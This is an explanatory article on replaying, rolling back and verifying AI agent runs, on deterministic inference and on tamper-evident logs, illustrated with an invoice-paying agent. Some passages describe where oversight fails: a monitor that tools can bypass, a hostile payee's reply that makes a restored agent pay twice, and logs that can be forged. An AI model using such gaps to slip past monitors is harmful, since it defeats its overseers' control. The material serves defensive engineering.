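# Replay, rollback and formal verification of AI agent actions

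## What does it mean to replay, roll back or verify an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. Agents edit code, query databases, send email and make payments, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Engineers can record a run and replay it to find out what happened, or roll an agent back to an earlier state after a mistake. They can also prove mathematically that the software around the model will block certain actions.

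Replay, rollback and verification matter mainly because agents' runs can be long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the chance that a whole run succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. This is only a baseline, since steps aren't independent and an agent can notice and repair errors. But 69 steps is not many for an agent. On an engineering benchmark introduced in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the average run contained between about 50 and 337 model and tool events, depending on the model.

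### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model plus a runtime, which many engineers call a harness. The runtime is the ordinary software that calls the model, carries out its actions and keeps its state. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the runtime to do something such as edit a file or send a payment. The runtime can then carry out or reject the request, so the survey distinguishes a proposed action from an executed one.

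Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs. The runtime builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message to the user instead. Each call shares an identifier with its output, so anyone reading the record later can match them.

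Zhuang and colleagues write the same loop in three lines, where *c* is the context (the text the model reads), *s* is the state of the environment, *u* is the model's decision and *o* is what comes back:

- uₜ ~ π(cₜ)
- (sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = T(sₜ, uₜ)
- cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, uₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The tilde in the first line marks a random draw, so the model π can make different decisions from the same context. The second line is the environment's response, which can also vary if the environment includes a bank or a website whose answers depend on the day. The third line is bookkeeping by the runtime.

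Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so the agent's working memory is text that the runtime holds and can copy. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so a runtime that needs the full history has to keep it somewhere else. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps an append-only log separate from both the loop and the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model's code runs. If the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log holds every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run.

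### A $500 invoice

Suppose a company gives an agent a supplier's invoice to pay. The agent reads the invoice, enters it in a ledger file, asks a manager for approval, pays $500 and emails the supplier a receipt. The run's trace is the ordered record of these actions. A full trace would also include the model call before each action.

| Step | Request | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file invoice.pdf | "$500 due to Northgate Supplies" | Nothing outside the agent's context |
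| 2 | Add a line to ledger.csv | One line added | The ledger file in the agent's workspace |
| 3 | Ask the manager to approve $500 to Northgate | Approved, single-use code A-17 | A record in the approval system |
| 4 | Pay Northgate $500, approval A-17, key K-1 | Accepted, bank reference P-88 | $500 leaves the company's account |
| 5 | Email Northgate a receipt for P-88 | Sent | A message in the supplier's inbox |

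An effect is a change that an action makes to anything outside the model's text. Step 1 has no effects, step 2 has one that the runtime can easily reverse, and the later steps change records in systems that other people run.

The request and the result should have separate entries in the trace. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a runtime that lets one agent supervise another, logs them as an intent and an outcome, so that a supervisor can read the intent and stop the action before there is an outcome. Separate entries also help after a crash. If the trace ends with a payment request and no reply, the bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid and the reply got lost. Step 4 includes the key K-1 for this case. K-1 is an idempotency key, which lets the bank recognise a repeat of the same request and ignore it.

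The commit is the point at which an effect becomes final or leaves for the outside world. For the payment, the natural commit point is when the bank accepts it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) places the commit earlier, when the runtime authorises the request, because nothing afterwards can withdraw that decision.

### Replay, re-execution and branches

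Replaying a run means running the agent's code again with recorded answers instead of live ones. In a replay of the invoice run, the code requests a decision from the model and gets the one recorded in the trace. When it then sends the bank a payment request, it gets the recorded reply, "accepted, P-88", and no money moves. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a debugging system that works this way up to a point the developer chooses. SymTrace intercepts each request and compares its position and content with the recorded one. If they match, it returns the recorded result; if they don't, the replay ends. From the chosen point onward, the model and the tools are live again.

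Re-execution means running the agent again with live model and tool calls. The agent might word the ledger entry differently or ask a different manager. If it reaches step 4, it sends a real payment, and the supplier may end up with $1,000.

The field uses "replay" to mean several different things. In LangChain's *Use time travel*, part of the documentation for the agent framework LangGraph, it means re-execution from an old checkpoint, so later model calls and outside requests run again and may return something new. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for embedding agents in other software, a replay is an append-only timeline of events, which developers can check against the expected order when they test a new version. A product advertised as having replay could offer any of these, but only SymTrace's kind lets a developer step through the payment again without risking a second one.

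A branch, which LangChain calls a "fork", is a second continuation of a run, started from one of its past states. For example, an operator could have the agent start again from the state after step 2, try two instalments of $250, and compare the outcome with the original run, whose history stays intact. Both continuations write to the ledger, so each needs its own copy of it. Yu and colleagues therefore copy the agent's files and running processes together in one step. Payments are harder to duplicate, because a payment made in a branch is real unless the runtime holds it back or substitutes a simulated bank.

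### Rollback and its boundary

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some or all of an agent's state at one moment, and rollback returns the state to that copy. In AgentRewind, a checkpoint is the pair (cₜ, sₜ), the model's context and the workspace files. Rollback reverts changed files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones. The runtime also adds a summary to the restored context, in which the agent describes what it learned from the abandoned attempt.

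A checkpoint's recovery boundary is the set of things it restores, and everything else stays as it is now. AgentRewind's boundary is the workspace directory. Suppose the invoice agent finishes and an operator rolls it back to the moment after step 1. The ledger line disappears, but the supplier still has the $500 and the email. The company now has a payment with no ledger entry, which never happened in the original run. The restored context also contains no trace of the payment unless the agent's summary includes it. Similarly, if an agent deleted a customer database outside the boundary, a rollback would not restore it.

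The remaining option for effects like these is compensation, a new action meant to offset the earlier one. A refund would restore the balance, but it depends on the supplier's cooperation and would leave two transactions on the bank statement.

Rolling an agent back doesn't remove the cause of a mistake either. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the traces of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again. The labels come from a model, so the split is rough, but it suggests that rollback often needs to be combined with another change, such as a corrected instruction or a note about what failed.

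### Specification, proof and trusted base

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. A specification for the invoice agent might require that every payment follow an approval of the same amount to the same payee, and that no approval cover more than one payment. The trace in the table meets this specification, but a trace with two payments under approval A-17 would violate it. A run that pays a forged invoice would still meet it if the manager approved the payment, because the specification doesn't require invoices to be genuine.

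*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares how the documentation of three agent frameworks describes what happens to completed work when a run stops and later resumes. CrewAI's documentation promises that completed work will not run again. The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation tells developers to make earlier work safe to run twice. LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks and reuses them. Because of these differences, a developer who moves the invoice agent from one framework to another could trigger a second payment without seeing an error message. Khan proposes to replace these loose descriptions with exact properties. One is that each effect fires at most once on a branch across any sequence of interrupts, crashes and resumes.

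A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program such as Lean has checked every step. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, because a faulty one fails the check. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which applies Lean to patent claims, treats the component that finds proofs as untrusted and relies on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks them.

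The trusted base is the part of a system that a proof assumes to be correct without checking. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), it consists of the Lean kernel, the translation of the paper's definitions into Lean, and a declared set of assumptions about the outside world. If the translation is wrong, Lean will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement.

The usual approach is to put a monitor between the language model and its tools. The monitor inspects each proposed action and allows, changes or blocks it. If every payment request passes through a monitor that correctly enforces the approval rule, the rule holds whatever the model proposes. This avoids having to prove anything about the model itself, which nobody knows how to predict in detail. *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting an agent's stored memory, has Lean theorems of this general form, which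 cover arbitrary agent strategies and independently chosen attacks. The Lean proofs do not cover its federated protocol or its probability bounds.

The theorem assumes that every payment request passes through the monitor, which is a large assumption. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. If the invoice agent could reach the bank through such a tool, the unapproved payment would still go out, even though the theorem about the monitor remained true.

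### What each guarantee covers

A replay guarantee means that, given the record of a past run, the agent's code will pass through the same logical history up to the chosen point. Luan and colleagues guarantee this only if the code behaves deterministically once it has the recorded answers and the developer resets, isolates or restores any outside state that matters. The guarantee covers only the recorded run, so an exact replay of the Northgate payment is no evidence of how the agent will handle tomorrow's invoice.

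Rollback guarantees that everything inside the recovery boundary matches the checkpoint immediately after a restore, but not what the agent does next. A proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, including future runs, but only for the property in its specification.

These guarantees can undermine one another. Suppose the monitor keeps its list of used approvals in the agent's workspace. A correct rollback to the moment after step 3 then marks A-17 as unused again, and the monitor allows a second payment. The list therefore has to be stored outside the recovery boundary. Zheng and colleagues base their design on such a record, which the agent cannot modify and a restore does not erase. In their example, an agent buying one laptop for a school returns to a checkpoint from before the school's approval. When the restored agent asks for approval again, the runtime reuses the one on record.

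### Where the ideas came from

The techniques are decades older than language models. Record-and-replay debuggers let programmers reproduce bugs that depend on timing. Researchers studying rollback recovery in distributed systems worked out how processes that exchange messages can return to a consistent state after a crash. They also ran into the output commit problem, which is that a rollback cannot recall a message that has already left the system. Commit and rollback come from database transactions. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced sagas, which use compensation to undo work too long to fit in a single transaction. Program proof goes back to the 1960s.

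These inherited methods are harder to apply to agents. Integrity checks can confirm that a ledger file is undamaged, but Wang and colleagues point out that an intact item in an agent's memory may still be false, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means. A more immediate difficulty is that protections against double payment assume a retry will repeat the original request. A conventional payroll program can restart and send the bank the same request under the same key. An agent's model writes the request again from scratch, and its output can vary even with random sampling switched off. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a $500 transfer to a payee called Bob. The transfer succeeds, but a malformed reply from a service that Bob controls then crashes the agent, and the runtime restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent pays again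 under a newly generated reference, so the bank treats the two payments as unrelated and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

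## How can a run be reproduced exactly when the model's answers vary?

Bob received $1,000 because the model wrote its payment request differently the second time. Engineers can prevent such differences between runs in two ways. Deterministic inference makes the model always give the same answer to the same prompt, but it requires control over the servers that run the model, which a company using a provider's API doesn't have. Record and replay, which SymTrace uses, gives the agent's code the model's recorded answers. It works with any model, but only for runs that somebody recorded.

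### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. Reusing the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, can make those draws repeat. But Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed cannot keep a web page from changing or a request from timing out. The table below adapts their list of sources of variation to the invoice agent.

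| Source of variation | What could differ in the invoice run | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model words the ledger entry differently | Fix the seed, or always take the highest-scoring token |
| Server batching | Other customers' requests change the rounding inside the model | Use deterministic inference |
| Silent model updates | The provider puts a new model behind the same name | Pin a version, if the provider offers one |
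| Context | The runtime retrieves a different note about Northgate from memory | Save the exact prompt |
| Tool answers | The bank reports a different balance | Save the answer, or a snapshot of the data |
| Clocks and identifiers | The agent writes today's date, or generates a new payment key | Save each reading |
| Scheduling | Two tool calls finish in the opposite order, or a timeout triggers a retry | Save the order of results |

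Sampling is the easiest source of variation to remove. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat two programming tasks 50 times each with greedy decoding and unchanged settings. The number of output tokens still varied, with a standard deviation of 43% of the mean on a task from the Python library Astropy and 103% on a task from SymPy, another Python library. In 31 of the 50 SymPy runs, the agent got stuck in a loop of useless tool calls and text.

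One reason is rounding. A double-precision number holds about 16 significant digits, so near 10¹⁶ the numbers a computer can represent are 2 apart, and 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Language models usually work with much shorter numbers, so their rounding is coarser. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but they can change which of two tokens scores higher when the scores are nearly equal.

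The order of the additions changes because servers process many customers' requests together, in a batch. The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor (unrelated to Lean's kernel). A kernel divides its work according to the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. With one request, two processors share the work, and the kernel computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The numbers are the same in both cases, but the rounding can differ.

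In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues argued on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that a model's answers vary because the batch being processed changes with how busy the server is. If a server runs the same batch through the same kernels twice, the results are normally identical to the last bit. Many engineers, including the developer Willison (2025), had instead blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order.

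Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models with greedy decoding, at three levels of server load. The wording of the solution changed with the load on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. The wording matters more for an agent than for someone who only wants the final answer, because each of the agent's responses becomes part of its next prompt. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but they had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch.

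Small chances of divergence compound over a run. If each step has a 0.98 probability of repeating exactly, given that all the earlier steps did, a 50-step run repeats exactly with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. One of the models on the AgentRewind benchmark averages 337 steps per run, and at that length the probability is about 0.1%. For a 50-step run to repeat nine times out of ten, each step would have to repeat with a probability of about 0.998.

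### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines' remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In the company's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 distinct responses with standard kernels and one with batch-invariant kernels, according to a forum summary that shares the title of the company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

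The fixed order slows the model down because a kernel can no longer divide up the work in whatever way suits the batch. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes the company's timings for one job on vLLM, an open-source system for serving models. The job took 26 seconds with the default kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement, which is still 61.5% longer than the default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, another open-source serving system. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request and derives the random draw from it, so an answer can be repeated without greedy decoding. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used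 a different sampling rule.

Deterministic modes slow larger models down more. Xin and colleagues served two models on four graphics processors each and measured the time per output token. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its standard mode, depending on the traffic, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing. The computation itself slowed down less, with a single generation step in SGLang's deterministic mode taking 1.36 to 2.00 times as long as in standard mode.

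Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, avoids most of this penalty. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, but results vary because the server switches between them as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that drive the switching and fixes them before the server starts. It took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long as the standard mode. But the fixed values have to suit the traffic. With values tuned for short chats, one workload of long documents took 4.17 times as long as it did with values tuned for it.

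#### Checking afterwards: LLM-42

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those from customers who don't care about repeatability. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 so that only the requests that need determinism pay for it. They noticed that most kernels change their order of addition only when the size of the input changes. A check that always runs on the same number of tokens will therefore always round in the same way. For a request that needs determinism, the server does the following:

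1. It generates a window of tokens, typically 32 or 64, with the fast kernels and in whatever batch is running.
2. It feeds those tokens through the model again in a single pass of fixed size, which gives the model's choice at every position.
3. It accepts the tokens up to the first disagreement, and takes the checking pass's token at that position.
4. It discards the rest of the window and continues generating from there.

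The server also replaces the intermediate results cached during fast generation with those from the check, because the two can differ slightly even where the tokens agree, and the differences would affect later tokens. No text reaches the user before the check, so a rollback never withdraws anything the user has read.

A longer window makes the check more efficient per token, but a mismatch wastes more work. The server regenerated 6.81% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46.41% with a window of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests at once. Gond and colleagues tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed determinism. Standard SGLang produced 931 tokens per second. SGLang's deterministic mode, which has to slow down the whole batch, produced 415, and LLM-42 produced 911.

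SGLang's own deterministic mode has since become faster. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, where that mode runs 1.76 times as fast as in the version LLM-42 came with. In their test, the deterministic mode raised the median response time by 39 to 49%. LLM-42 raised it less when 10% of requests needed determinism, but far more when half did. When all requests did, LLM-42 took about four to five times as long as Detent. It therefore suits a server with a few audit or test requests among ordinary traffic, but would be a poor choice for a company that wants every agent run to be repeatable.

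#### Padding the batch: CoRun

CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and controls the size of the input instead. A server first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the response token by token (decoding). CoRun runs each prompt's prefill alone, so no other request can affect it. For decoding, it fills the batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries. If the size is 32 and there are 20 active requests, it adds 12 dummies.

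The dummies waste some computation. Zhao and colleagues found that one decoding step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. The batch-invariant kernels therefore took 4.6 times as long as the standard ones, whereas Xin and colleagues measured a factor of at most 2.00 in SGLang. CoRun's advantage thus depends on which kernels a server would otherwise use.

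#### What operators can switch on today

LLM-42, CoRun and Detent are research systems built on SGLang or vLLM. SGLang and vLLM also have their own deterministic modes, which anyone can turn on with a start-up option in SGLang or an environment variable in vLLM. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. It lists support for recent Nvidia processors and some from AMD and Intel, and several dozen tested models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

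Deterministic settings can fail on models that are not on vLLM's list of tested models, so the list is worth checking. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw scores bit by bit under four kinds of variation: changing the batch, splitting the prompt into different-sized pieces, processing text in prefill instead of decoding, and reusing cached results. With Llama-3.1-8B, both of vLLM's batch-invariant configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list, all four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every kind.

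The comparison between prefill and decoding matters especially for agents. Suppose the invoice agent waits an hour for the manager's approval. The server may drop the agent's cached results to free memory and later recompute them from the prompt. Text that the model generated token by token now goes through prefill. In one SGLang configuration with Llama-3.1-8B, the scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decoding, although all 296 batch comparisons passed. So a mode can be batch-invariant and still give a different answer after a long pause.

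Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching cannot change a request's scores, assuming the compiler for its kernels is correct. It is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes but decodes faster than vLLM's.

Each of these guarantees applies only to a fixed setup. CoRun's, for instance, requires the same model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among processors. If a provider updates its model or moves it to newer chips, the guarantee no longer holds, and the provider may not tell its customers. Deterministic inference also doesn't stop the bank's answers from varying. To reproduce a run that uses tools, engineers have to record the tools' answers anyway, so they can record the model's too.

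### Recording every answer

Record and replay treats the agent's code as a function of the answers that reach it from outside. If the code is deterministic and receives the same answers in the same order, it will do the same thing. The procedure has six steps, of which the first four happen during the original run:

1. **Intercept.** Route everything that enters the agent's code through a recording layer. This includes model responses, tool results, clock readings and random numbers.
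2. **Normalise.** Remove details of each request that vary without changing its meaning, such as the order of fields or a connection header.
3. **Compute a key.** Apply a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, to the normalised request.
4. **Store.** Save the key, the answer and the position in the run.
5. **Match.** During a replay, run the agent's code from the start. Compute the key of each new request in the same way, compare it with the saved key at that position, and return the saved answer if they agree.
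6. **Stop.** If the keys differ, end the replay and report the position.

The recorder normalises and hashes each request in the original run, then saves the hash with the request's position in the run and the model's answer. During replay, it normalises and hashes each new request in the same way. If the hash matches the one saved for that position, the recorder returns the saved answer, and otherwise it stops.

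Most of the design difficulty is in choosing what *N* removes. If it removes too little, harmless differences stop the replay. For example, a prompt that includes the current time to the second will never match the recorded one unless the recording layer also replays the clock readings. If it removes too much, the replay can hide a real difference. A recorder that ignored the amount in a payment request would answer a request for $5,000 with the recorded receipt for $500.

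The position matters because an agent may make the same request twice and get different answers. Suppose the invoice agent asks the bank for the status of P-88 twice and gets "pending" the first time and "settled" the second. Both requests have the same key, so a recorder that looked up answers by key alone could return "settled" both times during replay. The replayed agent would then skip whatever it did in the original run while it waited.

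The recorder also needs a rule for requests that match no saved request. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which describes a testing framework for agents in finance, warns that a fixed list of answers isn't enough if the agent asks different questions. The safe rule is to stop the replay. Contacting the real service instead could send a real payment during debugging, and returning the closest saved answer would let the replay continue without reproducing the original run.

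#### agrepl

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line tool that records an agent's network traffic. A proxy intercepts the traffic between the agent and everything it contacts, decrypts it and saves it. During a replay, the tool blocks all outgoing connections and answers the agent's requests from the saved file. Because it works on network traffic, it needs no changes to the agent's code and doesn't depend on the programming language.

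Mudasiru ran 250 replays across five workloads and measured a fidelity of 1.0, meaning every replay reproduced its recording. The median step took 98.3% less time than in the original run because no step had to wait for a model. Replay looks up the recorded answers but runs the agent's own code again, so a bug in how that code handles an answer will reappear. The tool's README, Taiwrash's *agrepl*, describes replay as a lookup and not a re-execution, which is true only of the answers.

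A network proxy records only network traffic, so the replay may diverge if the agent's code reads the computer's clock, draws a random number or opens a local file that has since changed. If the difference changes a later request, that request's key won't match the recording and the developer will find out, but otherwise the replay will look perfect. Five workloads are too few to show how often this happens in practice.

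Commercial tools already include simpler versions of the technique. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes saving an agent's session to a file, called a cassette, and storing it with the test code. A support team can use this file to replay a customer's exact session. Docker advises developers to delete the cassette and record a new one after significantly changing the agent's instructions, because the model gave the saved answers under the old instructions.

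#### ActiveGraph

In agrepl the recording is a copy of a run that takes place elsewhere. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, makes the recording the agent's only source of state. In ActiveGraph, his runtime, nothing changes the agent's state directly. Each model response, tool result or new fact becomes an event at the end of a log, and a fixed function computes the state from the log. If *G* is the state and *e* an event, then

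*Gᵢ* = apply(*Gᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Two computers that start from the same *G₀* and the same log always reach the same state. An operator can also recover any earlier state by stopping the computation at the corresponding event.

For a full replay, the code that reacts to events must be deterministic too. Under Nakajima's rules, this code can read the clock, draw random numbers, generate new identifiers or contact the outside world only through the runtime, which records whatever it returns. Model calls are not deterministic the first time they run, so the runtime saves each response under a hash of the full request, including the instructions, the model's name and the tool definitions, and uses the saved response from then on.

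ActiveGraph does not check the code against these rules in advance. Its strict replay mode runs the code again, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. Its permissive mode, the default for loading a run, sends any request without a saved answer to the live model. Code that reads the clock directly will pass in permissive mode and normally fail in strict mode. However, code that behaves differently only at weekends would pass every strict replay from Monday to Friday, so Nakajima goes a little too far in regarding a successful strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible.

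In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three companies, making 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and producing 671 events. Two runs produce byte-identical logs. Even the first run uses saved answers, so the demonstration confirms that the logging system is deterministic but doesn't test it with a live model.

#### When is the guarantee exact?

SymTrace's guarantee requires deterministic code and matching requests. Luan and colleagues also require the task, code and configuration to stay the same, and the recorder to capture every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover the physical details of the run. Threads may interleave differently and network delays will differ, so a bug that depends on two threads writing to the ledger at the same instant may not reappear.

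*Proof of Execution* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a runtime that governs agents' actions, assuming that the runtime's interpreter is deterministic and receives no hidden input. The paper sorts whatever an agent depends on into three classes: deterministic code, which can be run again; data that the runtime can save, such as a file; and anything variable that the runtime did not capture, which the theorem doesn't cover. In practice, it is hard to know that this last class is empty. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, discussed below, cites earlier work on the easy mistake of saving a random generator's seed but not how many numbers the program has already drawn from it.

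### Durable execution

Business software has used the same method for years to survive crashes. With durable-execution engines such as the open-source Temporal, developers divide a program into two parts. The workflow is deterministic code that selects the next step. Activities do everything else, such as calling a bank or sending an email. The engine saves each activity's result in a history.

If the machine running the workflow crashes, another machine restarts the workflow code from the beginning. Whenever the code calls an activity that has already finished, the engine returns the result from the saved history instead of running the activity again. The code quickly gets back to where it was and continues live. If it requests something that doesn't match the history, the engine reports an error. In an agent built this way, each model call has to be an activity because its answer can vary.

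Temporal's rules for workflow code are nearly the same as Nakajima's, and it supplies its own clock and random generator for the same reason. But a debugging tool replays a finished run to examine it, while Temporal replays an unfinished run to complete it. This makes code changes more troublesome, because a workflow may wait for weeks, and if developers release a new version in the meantime, the new code has to fit a history that the old code produced. Temporal lets developers mark such changes so that old runs keep following the old code path.

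However, saved results don't solve the problem of the lost bank reply. The history shows the activity as unfinished and the engine may run it again, so the payment still needs its idempotency key.

### What an exact replay can show

With an exact replay of the invoice run, a developer can stop just before step 4, read the prompt that led to the payment and see how the code handled the approval. If the agent paid the wrong supplier, the replay will show whether the model output the wrong name or the runtime garbled it.

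However, the replay shows only what passed through the recording layer. Suppose the tool that adds a line to the ledger also emails the accounting department, then returns "one line added". The recorder saves only that reply, so every replay will be exact but none will reveal the email. *Proof of Execution* also points out that a replay is consistent with its own record but implies nothing about the outside world at the time of the replay. For example, the bank account in the recording may have since closed.

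A replay also does not show how often the agent would behave that way. A thousand replays of one run are still one observation of the model. The 250 replays of agrepl measure how well the recorder works, and would have scored just as highly if the agent had made the same mistake in every recording. Estimating a frequency requires re-executing the task with live model calls, as Pan and colleagues did. The agent got stuck in 31 of their 50 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48 to 74% for the true rate. A developer who had recorded only one of the other 19 runs could have replayed it indefinitely without seeing the problem.

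Deterministic inference with only one seed has the same limitation, because the model gives just one answer to each prompt. But an operator can run the task under 50 seeds, estimate how often an outcome occurs, and still reproduce any of the runs later. Deterministic inference also lets an outsider with the same model and setup check that the model produced a given response, which a recording alone can't prove.

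Whether a replay counts as exact also depends on what the developer compares, so a claim of perfect fidelity means little unless it states what had to match. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested this on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. It reconstructed the runs with different degrees of control and compared the printed output, the contents of the database or the benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict. One reconstruction method at first produced 26 more faithful runs than another, but only four more when the comparison used the database and the verdict. Those checks missed some differences in the underlying data.

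Some uses require a replay in which part of the run still executes. Pan and colleagues wanted to compare the speed of different servers on the same agent task, which is impossible if the agent takes a different path each time. Their system makes the model do all its usual computation, but replaces each token it picks with the recorded one. It also makes each tool call last as long as it originally did. On the Astropy task, this cut the variation in total time from 25.58% of the mean to 0.66%.

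### Can someone alter the log?

A replay is only as trustworthy as its log. If an employee changes the payee in both the saved payment request and the model response before it, the replay will show a payment that never happened. This matters most when the log serves as evidence, for instance in a dispute with a supplier. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping tamper-evident records of agent runs, reconstructs a run from a sealed file for this purpose. It guarantees deterministic results only when it substitutes saved model responses, not when it runs the agent live.

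A standard way to expose later edits is hash chaining, which goes back to work on digital time-stamps in the early 1990s. Each log entry gets a hash that covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the entry and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes the $500 in entry 4 of the invoice log to $50, *h₄* no longer matches the entry. The forger can recompute *h₄*, but then has to recompute *h₅*, which depends on it, and every later hash in the log. With a good hash function, nobody can find a different entry that produces the same hash.

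However, someone who controls the whole log can alter it and recompute every hash to produce a consistent chain. The method therefore works only if the latest hash is also kept somewhere the forger cannot reach, such as with an auditor. The auditor can also use this copy to detect whether anyone has removed entries from the end, since a shortened chain is still valid on its own.

Hash chaining can't reveal an action that the recorder never logged or a false entry that it wrote at the time. If the runtime never logs the email to Northgate, the chain runs from entry 4 to the next thing it did log, and every hash is correct. A runtime that logs each intent before acting, as Shepherd does, leaves a visible gap if only the outcome is missing. To find an action with no entry, an investigator has to compare the log with a record that the agent's runtime doesn't control, such as the bank statement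 or the mail server's log.

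## How can a runtime copy and restore a live agent with its environment?

An exact replay recovers the data the agent's code had at each step, but not the agent's environment. To continue a run from the middle, a runtime also has to restore the files and running programs. It can do this by starting from scratch and repeating the earlier actions, but this is slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed this approach on an agent that repairs software. One restore took 14.2 seconds, 96% of which was spent restarting the agent and repeating its actions. Most systems therefore save copies of the state as the agent works.

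### What today's checkpoints contain

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 agent systems in *Safe to Resume?* and found three common recovery boundaries, or limits on what a system saves and can restore. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI save only their own records, such as the conversation and the list of finished tasks. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent, save workspace files. E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, saves a whole sandbox, including the memory of its running programs.

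| System | What a checkpoint contains | When the system saves one | What a restore doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps in the workflow | Files, running programs, remote services |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, the agents' memory | After each task, by default | Files, running programs, remote services |
| Hermes | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Before a file edit, or a command it recognises as destructive | Most of the conversation, running programs, files elsewhere, remote services |
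| Cline | All files in the workspace, linked to a point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs, files elsewhere, remote services |
| E2B | The sandbox's files and memory | When the developer's code requests it | Remote services |

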